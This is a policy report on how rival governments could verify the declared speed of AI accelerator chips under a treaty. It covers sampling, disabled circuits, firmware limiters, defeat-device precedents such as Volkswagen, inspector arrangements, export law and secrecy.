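US export rules already create this incentive. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies can apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are "at or below" the declared figures. The laboratory chooses the testing method and may test a sample that it picks itself. Choosing a method is hard because timing a program shows only that a chip is at least that fast, so a chip that someone had slowed down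 would pass easily.

### Hand-picked samples

Small differences in manufacturing and cooling make some chips of the same model faster than others. *PRISM* (2025), a study of training on large clusters, timed a matrix-multiplication program on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs from several generations and found differences of 1.64 to 14.04 percent. *GEM* (2026) measured chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia and found that the same chips stayed fastest and slowest when the amount of work changed. An owner could identify its slowest chips once and send only those for testing. If a model's chips varied by 14 percent, the slowest might be about 7 percent below the average, more than twice START's tolerance.

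To guard against hand-picked slow chips, the inspecting party could draw chips at random from a list of serial numbers. If individual speeds had a standard deviation of 3 percent, the average of 25 chips would typically be within 0.6 percent of the average for the whole list.

Random draws would also catch an owner that had mixed some much faster chips into its production. If a share p of the chips on the list is secretly fast, the chance of drawing at least one in n attempts is:

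1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 5 percent of the chips ran faster than declared, inspectors would need to draw 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, or 299 if only 1 percent did. But if 5 percent of the chips ran twice as fast as declared, the owner's total computing power would rise by only 5 percent. Cheating on a larger scale is easier to find. If 30 percent of the chips were fast, inspectors who drew ten would have less than a 3 percent chance of missing them all.

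Inspectors who draw chips from the owner's list cannot draw one the owner has left off it. Tracking chips from the factory could reveal such omissions, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible because three companies make the high-bandwidth memory and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Tracking works much better for Nvidia than for Huawei, which depends on Chinese factories. The inspectors would also have to seal the chips they drew, or the owner could load different firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) before the test.

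### Switched-off circuits

Chip makers often switch off part of a chip, either to sell a cheaper version or to stay within a legal limit. In 2022 Nvidia responded to US export controls with the A800, a version of its A100 for Chinese customers. The A800 sent data to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Its other main specifications were the same or almost the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. The Biden administration moved to close this gap in the controls in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

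Nvidia made much deeper cuts in a later chip for China, the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives its peak 16-bit speed as 148 trillion operations a second, about 15 percent of the H100's. Since the H20 has 59 percent of the H100's cores, each core must do this arithmetic at about a quarter of the H100's rate. A speed test would give the same result whether Nvidia had permanently removed the missing capability or was limiting it with a setting.

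The H20 also shows how a chip can get a low rating without deception. Its 8-bit peak of 296 trillion operations a second gives it a TPP of about 2,400, compared with 15,800 for the H100, so under a cap based on TPP a state could hold almost seven H20s in place of each H100. Yet SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, presumably the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

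Inspectors could look for missing speed by comparing a chip's test results with its physical properties, as they would to find its peak speed. Each property gives a rough answer:

- **Die area.** Nvidia's RTX 4090 and its Chinese version, the 4090D, use the same design of die, which has 72 processing clusters. Nvidia enabled 64 of them in the 4090 and 57 in the 4090D, according to TechPowerUp. An estimate from the die would therefore rate the 4090D 26 percent too high.
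- **Memory.** An owner is unlikely to pay for fast memory that the arithmetic units cannot use. But for each 16-bit operation, the H20 has more than five times the memory bandwidth of Rubin, and its specifications are public.
- **Power.** The US export rule requires the exporter to declare a chip's peak power draw. If a chip with cooling and power supplies for 1,000 watts drew only 500 under full load, part of it would probably be idle. An owner that expected this check could have the hidden circuits do pointless work during the test.

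These comparisons can raise suspicion but cannot settle a rating. A firmer default, like the CFE treaty's MT-LB rule, would count disabled circuits in full until the owner showed that the change was permanent. The circuits would have to be disabled by burning tiny fuses inside the chip during manufacture, rather than by a firmware setting. Nvidia used both methods in the 4090D. It enabled fewer clusters, added limits in firmware and drivers, and gave the card its own device ID so that owners could not load the 4090's firmware.

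To check the fuses, inspectors would need the chip's design and probably a microscope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them, to make sure that nobody has built in a way around the treaty's monitoring features. The same examination could also reveal a hidden switch that changes the chip's speed.

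### The cryptocurrency limiter of 2021

Nvidia's attempt to slow down its own graphics cards is the best evidence of how long a firmware limit lasts. In early 2021 people were buying the cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running one calculation over and over, and Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new RTX 3060's drivers would detect specific attributes of the mining program and cut its speed by about half.

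Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware kept anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. In March, Nvidia itself released a developer driver that inadvertently removed the limit on some systems, the company admitted in a statement quoted in Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The limiter had worked for less than a month. Nvidia then changed the limiter so that cards shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*.

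A program called NBMiner brought mining on the later cards back to 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit completely on some cards, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate rose from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using miners, Nvidia removed the limiter in an ordinary driver update without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

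If two governments had rated the RTX 3060 by its mining speed in February 2021, they would have measured about half the speed some owners got from the same card in March. Nvidia was trying to keep its limit on mining speed in place, but a government that had slowed its own chip for a test could remove the limit whenever it liked.

A treaty could ban anyone from running a chip above its tested speed. The test would have to measure peak speed, because better software can raise a chip's sustained speed. The ban would also need a margin for normal differences between chips, though a cheat could exploit a margin of several percent. The parties would need a way to report accidental violations, since even Nvidia lost control of its limiter by mistake.

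Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the firmware, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprints of chips in use. The owner would have to notify the other party of each update, and the parties would retest the chip if the update affected its speed. This check is weak because the chip itself usually reports which firmware it is running, and the owner designed the chip. Inspectors would have more reason to trust the result if they could read the firmware directly from its memory chip with their own equipment.

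### Software that is worse than it could be

An owner can get a low score without a hidden switch by having a few inexperienced engineers write the test program and better ones improve it afterward. Inspectors would find it very hard to prove bad faith, because honest first versions are often slow.

Rating chips by their peak speed would remove most of this problem. If the parties also wanted to rate a chip by its speed on a reference workload, they could follow START's rule for warheads and use the highest figure from any test. That figure could come from a joint test session, a customer's published benchmark or the other government's laboratory. An owner that submitted weak software would then benefit only until someone measured a higher speed.

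Tests could take a long time to show the real performance of a chip that few outsiders can use, since the owner might keep its best software private. Retests after major software releases would help, but the owner would decide which releases to announce. Retests would also have to become more frequent as AI agents take over the tuning of low-level programs. The US export rule requires exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch or since earlier shipments, which is a simple form of this follow-up.

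### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

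Volkswagen reduced its cars' performance during emissions tests to meet a limit and restored it afterward, as an owner could do to hide a chip's speed. Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the method from the engine computer's software in *How They Did It*. Regulators test a car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. For several such tests, Volkswagen's software stored the smallest and greatest distance a car could have covered at each moment. If the engine temperatures and air pressure at the start were within a normal range, the software treated the drive as a test until the distance no longer fitted any of the stored tests, then switched to its road settings.

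A detector of this kind can be crude, because it only has to avoid missing a real test. If it mistakes an ordinary drive for a test, the car runs cleanly for a while and nobody notices. General Motors used a simpler detector in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine ran dirtier whenever the air conditioning was on. The company had to recall the cars and pay an $11 million fine.

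A chip's firmware could work in the same way, running slowly until it detected that it was not in a test. The sign might be a job that had lasted two weeks, a connection to thousands of other chips, or a secret code from the owner. Nvidia's mining limiter shows that drivers can detect a particular program and slow it down. Ferrara's definition of a defeat device requires a way to detect the test, a hidden change in behaviour, and a better result in the test than in ordinary use. The limiter would not meet this definition, because Nvidia announced it in advance.

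*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) attributes the weakness of the European emissions test to its single, precisely defined setup, so the natural remedy is to vary the test. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment with two altered versions of the European driving schedule, each differing from the original by less than 15 kilometres an hour. The car emitted 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide on one of them as on the official schedule, but the difference on the other was small. Inspectors testing a chip would likewise have to try several changes, such as different table sizes, program names, running times and numbers of connected chips. Ferrara proposes a similar procedure for AI models, which changes one possible trigger at a time and looks for a sudden change in behaviour.

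A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test cars under any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The letter, Bunker's *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (2015), also reminded them that they had to supply production cars on request. But varied tests cannot catch every method of detecting a test. The Fiat 500X had a timer, which relied on official tests being short. No joint test session could outlast a chip timer set to two weeks or a month, and varying the test program would not reveal that the firmware was waiting for a secret code.

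Reading the firmware is more direct. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for Volkswagen's method and found it in 406 of 924 software images. The program took less than two minutes per image on average. But they already knew what to look for, and their program could not have found Fiat's timer. They also had copies of the software, many from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. A chip maker would be much less willing to share its firmware with a rival state.

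The parties could also ban such devices by name. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) compares the nearly identical American and European definitions. The European one covers any part of the design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" in order to make the emission controls less effective in normal use. A treaty could adapt this to cover any part that senses such conditions in order to make a chip run faster in normal use than in the test. It would need an exception for chips that slow down to avoid overheating, like the American exception for protecting a vehicle from damage. An accused government would probably rely on that exception in its defense.

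### From the tested sample to the installed chips

In a single session, inspectors can guard against hand-picked samples if they draw the chips from a complete list, and against switched-off circuits if they may examine the die. They cannot rule out a firmware limit, weak software or a mechanism that detects testing, because the chip would regain its speed only after they had left. Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring emissions from cars in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. By then the software had deceived the EPA for seven years (Daly and Krisher, 2015). In December 2014, while California's regulators were investigating, Volkswagen released software that also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel.

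Recent work on verifying AI agreements concentrates on hidden data centres rather than on chips whose performance is understated. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in eight proposals, and none of the entries is a check of a chip's declared speed, though several could help with one.

The cheapest check is to buy the same chip on the open market and run the agreed programs on it. A government could do this without telling the owner, so there would be no joint session for the chip's firmware to detect. But the version sold abroad may differ from the one used at home, as with the A100 and A800, and some chips never go on sale.

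Inspectors could also pull chips at random from the racks of a declared data centre and run the small programs on them there, using the firmware already installed. This is the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road, and it would catch a timer that had already run out. The owner might still send the chips a signal before the inspectors arrived. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras in data centres to show that nobody tampers with the chips or moves them, which would make a last-minute swap harder. These measures would not cover chips in undeclared places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies and governments own 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to particular owners.

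Computing records offer a further check. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides for monitoring how much chips are used and for rerunning declared work to confirm that the owner described it truthfully. The same records would show how fast the chips had been:

speed per chip = operations in the job ÷ (number of chips × time)

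Suppose a laboratory declares that it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips for 20 days. At 60 billion operations per token, the job took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so each chip must have averaged about 347 trillion operations a second. If the joint test session had measured 240 trillion on a similar task, the job should have taken 29 days. Either the chips were at least 45 percent faster than their rating or the laboratory had newer software, and in both cases the other party could ask for a retest.

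The owner could hide the discrepancy by claiming to have used more chips or more time than it did. It would then have to leave chips idle or use them for undeclared work, and meters on the data centre's power lines could expose a large difference between declared and actual activity.

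## Who would run a session, where and on what schedule

Inspectors need special skills to draw chips at random, read firmware and recognise a badly written test program, and a treaty has to let people with those skills into the other country. Under START, the two governments agreed on lists of inspectors long before anyone travelled.

### START's inspector lists

START's inspection protocol, in the text from the Federation of American Scientists, let each party list up to 400 inspectors, all of them its own citizens. New START later cut the maximum to 300. A party could change its list only once in 21 days and add at most 30 names each time. The other party then had 20 days to accept or reject each person and 30 days to issue visas valid for at least two years. According to the US government's commentary on the protocol, also from the Federation of American Scientists, these limits kept the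 background checks manageable for the FBI.

A government could reject a proposed inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory or had a criminal conviction, or if it had expelled them before. It could reject, for any reason, the monitors who watched the gates of missile factories for weeks at a time. According to the commentary, inspectors posed less of a spying risk than monitors because they stayed for a shorter time and moved around less freely.

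A chip engineer would also stay only a week or two, but could learn far more than an inspector taking measurements. A host would therefore probably want the right to reject anyone, but could use it to turn down every competent engineer on the list. One compromise would be to keep START's narrow grounds for rejection and also let each side reject a few people a year without giving a reason.

START's inspectors had most of a diplomat's protections. The host could not arrest them, prosecute them or read their papers, but it could examine their equipment on arrival, and the inspectors had to obey local laws. These protections would matter to engineers testing chips too. China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, so an American leaving Shenzhen with timing data from Ascend chips might fear arrest. A Chinese engineer leaving California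 might fear a trade-secrets charge. Engineers on an ordinary company visit have no immunity, because it comes from an agreement between governments.

### A team of ten

Ten visitors, START's usual limit for an exhibition, would probably be enough for a chip session too, if they had the right skills. Under START, the leader could split the team into groups of two or more. An illustrative staffing plan might look like this:

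| Role | Side | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Visiting | 1 | Agrees each day's plan with the host and signs the results |
| Measurement specialists | Visiting | 3 | Check dies and serial numbers, and log power, clock speed and temperature |
| Compiler engineers | Visiting | 4 | Adapt the agreed programs to the chip and run them |
| Interpreters | Visiting | 2 | Translate technical discussions and the report |
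| Operators | Host | 6 | Run the servers, power and cooling |
| Maker's engineers | Host | 4 | Explain the software and run the maker's own program |
| Security officers | Host | 2 | Control what visitors see and carry |
| Referees | Neither | 2 | Draw the sample, keep the seals and record whether each run followed the rules |

START had no referees, and if two people disagreed about the length of a missile stage, they could measure it again. In a chip test, a program can fail because of a wrong setting, a driver fault or an overheated server, so a referee has to record whether a failed run counts before the two sides see how it affects the rating.

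The compiler engineers would be the hardest to find, at least for the United States. Many Chinese engineers know CUDA well, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips for years. Few Americans have similar experience with Huawei's CANN, and US export rules discourage American companies from using Ascend chips. So the American team would need more help from Huawei than the Chinese team would need from Nvidia, and more time to prepare.

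Company staff could take part on the host's side without much difficulty. START required the host to include people from the inspected site among the escorts, and a new chip's maker knows it best. Including company staff on the visiting side would be harder. START's inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting party but did not have to be government employees. Many of the Americans who monitored the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk worked for a U.S. contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

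An Nvidia engineer who visited Huawei, however, would see a competitor's product close up, perhaps before its launch, and would have a personal interest in the result. START barred inspectors from commercial activity for personal profit while they were in the host country, but that would not stop them from using what they had learned when they got home. A chip agreement could exclude employees of chip makers from visiting teams and bar team members from joining a chip maker for two years after a visit. Governments would then recruit from national laboratories, universities and companies that buy chips but do not design them.

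### In the maker's country

Holding the session in the maker's country, as START did for exhibitions, has a big legal advantage because the hardware never crosses a border. The maker also has the servers, power supply and cooling that a large test needs. Under START, the host paid for the visitors' food, lodging and local transport. A chip agreement could do the same, since each government would take a turn as host.

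The weakness of testing in the maker's country is that the host controls the building. It could send a signal over the network or the power line that made the chips run slowly, and visitors who depended on its equipment might not notice. Visitors would have to bring their own power meters and clocks, and be able to disconnect the test servers from every outside network. Still, a pod of thousands of chips may be impractical to test anywhere else.

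### A neutral laboratory

National metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' standards of measurement, are the best precedent for neutral testing. The American institute, NIST, and the Chinese one, NIM, both belong to a 1999 arrangement under which institutes recognise each other's measurements, partly on the basis of regular comparisons.

In 2019 both took part in the first comparison of kilograms made under the new definition of the unit. Seven institutes each determined the mass of their own metal standards with their own equipment. One of the seven, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, then compared the standards with each other. The two most precise results disagreed. Since 2021 the institutes have used a "consensus value" for the kilogram, which they intend to drop once their results match well enough. So scientists from rival countries can agree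 on a figure to work with while they still disagree about whose measurement is right.

In a joint test of AI chips, the same sealed accelerators would go to an American laboratory and then to a Chinese one. Each laboratory would run the agreed programs and submit its results to a neutral institute before seeing the other's, as participants do in metrology comparisons. Neither side would have to supervise the other, and a large difference between the results would show that someone had tuned the software badly or tampered with a chip.

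The precedent is limited because the institutes compare physical quantities such as mass, time and voltage, not computing speed, and have little to gain from cheating. With chips, both laboratories would have a reason to distort their results, so the neutral institute would probably have to repeat some of the tests itself.

Both teams could instead meet at a laboratory in a third country. Singapore would be an obvious candidate, but in November 2026 the United States began requiring new licences for advanced AI chips sent there and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary had found a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Switzerland, which is not one of the five, might be easier.

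### An accredited third party

The US rule of January 2026 on chip exports to China already relies on outside laboratories to test the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, run the tests there and have the expertise to check the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth and memory size. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the sale except its testing fee. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security before the chips leave the country.

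The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it. A laboratory that wants more business therefore has a reason to be lenient, although the bureau can revoke its qualification at any time and for any reason. If that happens, the exporter cannot use the easier licence review until it finds another laboratory.

China could not accept this arrangement for a joint test, because one government sets the criteria and can dismiss the laboratory at will. The parties would have to approve laboratories together, pay them from a common fund and let their joint commission decide whether to dismiss them. They could start with existing accreditation, because testing laboratories in both countries work under the same international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and the American and Chinese accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations.

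Accreditation shows that a laboratory keeps proper records and calibrates its instruments, but not that its staff can get good performance out of an unfamiliar chip. Third-party laboratories would therefore be most useful for routine work, such as running small programs on variants of a chip that the two governments had already tested together.

For a new type of chip, the most practical plan is probably a session in the maker's country, followed by repeat tests of a few sealed chips at a neutral laboratory. At the session, visitors could work with the maker's engineers and full-size systems, and the later tests would be outside the host's control. If the results differed, the parties could look for the cause before the maker had sold many more chips.

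### Export law on both sides

The US Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world might break US law. It reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips with American software or equipment and without the licences it needed. The prohibition also covers buying, storing, lending, transporting and servicing such chips, and the penalties include prison. The three models are only examples, and the guidance also covers any other Chinese chip above the US control threshold. The Ascend 950DT, with a TPP of 8,000, is well above the basic threshold of 4,800.

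Under an exception at the end of the guidance, the bureau will not act against anyone who obtains such a chip solely to evaluate its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. An American laboratory can therefore already buy one Ascend chip and measure its speed. But the exception refers to "an individual IC" (integrated circuit), so it might not cover a training run on 64 linked chips. It also might not protect an American who ran programs on a chip in Huawei's laboratory without obtaining it. The bureau's existing licence exceptions would not help because the restriction requires a separate waiver, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

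Nvidia's chips face a different obstacle, which is US export licensing. In guidance on its licence rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any organisation headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. A Chinese team would therefore need a licence to take possession of a Rubin in Geneva. Testing over the internet would not avoid the problem, because in November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting time on Nvidia chips abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

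If Chinese engineers came to California, the chip could stay where it was, but their conversations with Nvidia's staff might still count as exports. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Compiled programs are exempt, so Nvidia could probably let visitors use its finished libraries, but it might need a licence before its engineers showed them the source code or explained how the compiler worked. Nvidia would need a licence to share almost any American technology with Huawei employees, because Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019.

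There is a precedent for relaxing that last restriction. In June 2020 the bureau allowed American companies to share some technology with Huawei in bodies that write technical standards, because companies unsure of the law had been staying silent in meetings that Huawei attended. An exemption for joint test sessions could follow the same model.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when controlled goods, technology or data leave the country or when a Chinese citizen or company provides them to a foreigner. It also forbids Chinese organisations from sending export-control information abroad if this might endanger national security. Whether a given Ascend document falls under the law depends on the government's control lists, and state-secrets law could apply as well. Companies can also face conflicting American and Chinese rules. A week after the American guidance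 on Ascend, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions.

| Step in a session | Legal obstacle | Exemption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, or a neutral laboratory, run programs on Ascend chips | US guidance of May 2025 | US waiver covering use, storage and transport, including for linked chips |
| A Chinese team receives or rents an Nvidia chip abroad | US chip licence rules | Licence for named chips, which must be returned or destroyed |
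| Nvidia engineers explain their software to Chinese visitors | US rules on releasing technology | Licence listing the visitors and the documents |
| Huawei engineers explain their software to American visitors, or ship chips abroad | Chinese export-control and secrecy law | Approval from the commerce ministry and clearance of the test data |

Most of the American obstacles are regulations, which the agency that wrote them can change quickly. The bureau issued its January 2026 rule without first asking for public comment. The Chinese government could also approve what its own companies disclose. However, the exemptions would have to be in place before the first notice of a new chip, because license reviews could take up most of a short schedule even if the licensing office were cooperative.

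### When the notice should go out

A treaty could require a chipmaker's government to announce a new chip when the first samples leave the factory, when volume production begins, or when a customer first uses the chip. The release plans of Nvidia and Huawei show what each choice would mean in practice.

Nvidia's Rubin sales reached $20 billion in the first quarter of shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If a government gave notice only then and the whole process took 130 days, Nvidia would ship about 310,000 more chips before anyone signed a report, at its December rate of 72,000 a month.

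First deployment comes even later, and outsiders have difficulty dating it. In September 2026, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 pods of Ascend 950 chips. TechNode, reporting on the same conference, put the number of pods with the older 910C at 1,000. A treaty that relied on the deployment date could lead to a dispute before any test began.

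A session could be held earliest when the first sample chips are available, much as START required notice when a prototype was about to leave its factory. But the maker may still change the specifications, as Nvidia did with Rubin's memory bandwidth, so inspectors might confirm a figure that is wrong for the finished product. Makers are also most secretive before a launch, and there are too few samples to choose from at random.

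The parties could combine the two earlier dates by giving notice when the first samples go to a customer and testing chips from the first production batch. Until both sides signed a report, each chip would count at a provisional rating based on its declared peak speed plus a margin. With a 10 percent margin, 144,000 chips shipped over two months would count as 158,400, which would give the maker's government a reason to finish the test quickly. To keep the other government from stalling, the declared speed would be accepted if its team failed to arrive by an agreed date.

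Release dates can also move. Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, so a session scheduled by counting back from the original launch date would have been mistimed. Scheduling from the shipment of samples avoids this problem because the shipment has already happened.

Huawei plans to follow the 960DT with the 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wallstreetcn's report lists the pods built from Ascend 960 chips for the third and fourth quarters of 2027, and the Ascend 970 and 980 for 2028 and 2029. Nvidia announced in 2025 that Rubin Ultra would arrive in the second half of 2027, and said in November 2026 that its roadmap was on track. Epoch AI expects Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra, to ship in 2028. Huawei and Nvidia alone would need at least three sessions in 2027, and the other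 American and Chinese chip makers would add more.

### An illustrative calendar

Where START allowed at most 30 days between notice and exhibition, a chip session might take more than four months from notice to report:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Maker ships its first samples to a customer, and its government sends the notice and a provisional declaration sheet |
| 5 | Other government names its team and proposes any new inspectors |
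| 20 | Both sides settle the programs, precisions and measuring equipment |
| 35 | Host has issued visas, and visiting engineers get access to a sample chip and its compiler |
| 35–105 | Engineers adapt the programs and rehearse them |
| 105 | Both sides freeze the software and record its fingerprint |
| 110 | Referees draw 25 chips from the first production batch and seal them |
| 117 | Visiting side gives 72 hours' notice of arrival, as under START |
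| 120 | Team arrives, and the host examines its equipment |
| 121 | Safety briefing, die measurements and serial numbers |
| 122–124 | Small programs on all 25 chips |
| 125–128 | Reference workloads, including runs on linked chips |
| 129 | Repeat runs where readings disagreed |
| 130 | Team leaders sign the report |

If production began late, the draw and all later steps would be delayed too. The visit would last ten days, compared with one under START, mainly because the team would test 25 accelerators and then run them together.

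A period of 15 to 30 days would be too short, mainly because of the ten weeks of software work. START's inspectors could measure every missile with the same tape measures, but test programs have to fit each new chip's number formats, memory and compiler. Some of the tools for adapting them may not be public yet. According to Huawei's text of its 2025 keynote, the company promised to time the open-source releases of future CANN versions to its product launches, so visitors preparing before a launch would need private copies.

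Even with the maker's help, the work can go badly, as it did for DeepSeek on Ascend chips. Ten weeks is a guess, and AI agents that tune low-level programs may shorten it considerably. Engineers would still need some time on the real chip to find out why a program was slow.

The inspector list alone could make it impossible to keep to START's schedule. A government might need a specialist in a new number format who was not on its list. If it had changed the list the day before the notice arrived, it would have to wait nearly 21 days to change it again, and the visa could take another 30 days. The specialist might arrive 51 days after the notice, three weeks after START's latest date for an exhibition.

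Under START, if inspectors forgot an agreed instrument, or it broke through no fault of the host, the host could refuse to offer another method. A host that applied the same rule to software could send visitors home after their program crashed on the first morning, so the calendar includes a rehearsal on a sample chip. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests, under which visitors also brought complicated equipment, required 200 days' notice.

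Later sessions could be shorter. If the Ascend 960PR has the same compute die as the 960DT, as the two Ascend 950 variants do, the visitors could reuse their programs and test mainly the memory, which might take only a month. START let a team already in the country go on to another exhibition with 24 hours' notice. Under a similar rule, the Americans who tested the 960PR in the third quarter of 2027 could stay to test the first Ascend 960 pods.

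## Keeping chip designs and software secret during a session

An engineer who spends ten days in a rival's laboratory can learn a lot that is irrelevant to the chip's rating. Some of it has no value, because anyone can learn it by buying the chip. Other details could cause the maker to lose a supplier, or help a foreign intelligence service break into computers belonging to the maker's customers.

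### What visitors could learn

| Secret | How a visitor could learn it | Sensitivity if the chip is on open sale | Sensitivity if the chip never leaves its country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | Seeing or photographing a bare die | Low | High |
| Memory supplier | Reading the marks on the memory stacks | Low | High if the supplier could face sanctions |
| Manufacturing process | Examining a die under a microscope | Low | High |
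| Internal timing | Running many small programs of different sizes | Low | Medium |
| Compiler methods | Working with the compiler for weeks | Medium, since buyers get the finished software but often not the source code | High |
| Firmware | Copying it from the chip or its board | Medium | High |
| Security flaws | Running unusual programs, reading firmware | High | High |

The circuit layout of a chip on open sale is hard to keep secret because some companies are in the business of taking chips apart. They dissolve the packaging, grind the die down layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope.

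In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyze them, found that a die in Huawei's Ascend 910B had come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export rules. It alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A year later TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and again found TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

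These teardowns revealed more about Huawei's suppliers than visitors with a caliper would learn in a joint test session. They also show that a supplier's name can be more sensitive than a circuit diagram. Huawei said in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use high-bandwidth memory it had designed itself. If American engineers saw a factory's mark on one of the memory stacks, the US government could try to cut that factory off from foreign equipment.

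Internal timing is almost as easy to get from a commercially available chip. In 2018 researchers at the trading firm Citadel worked out the sizes and speeds of the internal memories in Nvidia's Volta GPU by timing small programs on it.

Security flaws stay sensitive even after a chip goes on sale, because every chip of that model in use has them. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto corrupted data in an Nvidia graphics card's memory by repeatedly reading the same locations. To an observer, their program would look much like an ordinary memory test. That summer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips have none.

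Some chips fall between the two groups. For years Google rented out time on its TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centres, but did not sell them. Customers could measure how fast programs ran on a TPU but could not take one apart.

### Secrecy rules in START and New START

Under START, the exhibiting party chose the site and the measuring points, and its escorts took the photographs. New START kept these rules and tightened some others. A START inspector needed only his own government's consent to talk about what he had seen, according to the US government's commentary on the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. New START required both governments' consent, and this requirement still applied after an inspector left the job, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

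The rule stopped inspectors from publishing their findings but not from reporting them at home. That did little harm in a missile treaty, since the length of a Russian missile had no commercial value to American companies. But a report on an Ascend chip might be useful to Nvidia. A chip agreement would therefore have to forbid governments from sharing the results with their own chip makers, and nobody could check whether the governments complied. Keeping valuable details out of the report would be safer.

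Under New START, the host country's escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country, to make sure it could not do anything unrelated to the inspection. Both sides presumed that models on an agreed list were harmless, but the host could still object that a particular device had been modified. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host could impound a suspect device where the escorts had examined it, and the team had to take it home at the end of the visit. Inspectors could not use their own phones or other personal electronics at the inspection site.

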